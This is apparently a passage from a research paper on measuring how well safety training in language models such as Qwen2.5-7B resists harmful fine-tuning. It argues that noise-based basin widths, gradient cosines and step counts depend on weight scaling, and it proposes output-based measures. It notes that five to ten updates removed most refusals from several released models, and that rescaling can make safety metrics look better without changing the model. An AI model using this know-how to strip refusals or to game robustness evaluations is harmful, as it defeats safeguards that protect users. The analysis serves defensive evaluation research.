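Peng and colleagues' noise passes this test because they scale it to the length of each layer. If a layer becomes α times as long, so does its noise, and dividing the next layer by α cancels both increases. The plot of attack success keeps the same shape. But this works only when whole layers are rescaled. SpecDef enlarges a few directions within a matrix, which makes the matrix much longer, so noise scaled to its length grows in every direction. The added layers shrink only the enlarged directions, and the larger noise in the others would overwhelm the model. The basin would then look far narrower even though SpecDef had not changed the model's outputs.

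Chen and colleagues used noise of the same size for every weight, so their basin widths depend on how the weights are scaled. The average damage from small noise is proportional to the sum of all curvatures, and Dinh and colleagues show that rescaling can make this sum arbitrarily large. The lengths of 251 for the noise and 0.071 for the harmful run therefore apply only to Qwen2.5-7B as released, but they can be compared with each other because both start from the same weights. Comparisons between models of different sizes are less reliable. The Qwen2.5 models probably have similar scalings because their training methods were similar, but the finding that larger models have wider basins would be stronger if it also held for noise proportional to the length of each layer's weights.

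Cosines between gradients are just as sensitive to scaling. Suppose the safety gradient is (1, 1) and the gradient of a harmless task is (1, −1), which is perpendicular to it. Doubling the first weight and halving the second leaves the model's outputs unchanged but turns these gradients into (0.5, 2) and (0.5, −2), with a cosine of −0.88. A small gradient step on the task now damages safety. The curvature theory of Springer and colleagues assumes that the first task gradient has almost no component in the sensitive directions. Whether this holds depends on the scaling as well as on the model's behaviour and the data. The scaling also affects how strongly the Fisher matrix is concentrated in a few directions, although it doesn't change the number of directions with exactly zero curvature.

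Measuring changes in a model's outputs instead of its weights avoids the problem. Dinh and colleagues point out that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, does not depend on how the weights represent them. For small updates, the quadratic formula ½ΔθᵀFΔθ approximates this divergence. Its value stays the same if the update is rescaled together with the weights, because the changes in F and Δθ cancel. Researchers could therefore report how much a model's output probabilities have changed by the time its refusals fail. An optimiser that measures its steps this way, such as natural gradient descent, would also follow a path that does not depend on the rescaling, provided the steps are very small.

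Curvature can also be corrected for this rescaling by multiplying the curvature along a weight by the square of that weight. The product stays the same because one term falls by a factor of α² as the other rises by the same factor. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) already describes a flatness measure with this kind of invariance. Such a measure makes comparisons between models fairer, but it can't predict the number of gradient steps by itself, because the step count does change with the scaling.

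Step counts with gradient descent or Adam have no correction of this kind. The best alternative is to try many learning rates and optimisers on each model and report the lowest count. Even then, a low count is more informative than a high one. Five to ten updates removed most refusals from several released models, and that result holds for those models however their weights are scaled, because an attacker needs only one fast method. A count of several thousand would be much weaker evidence of safety, because an attacker might need only a few updates with another learning rate or another set of weights that gives the same outputs.
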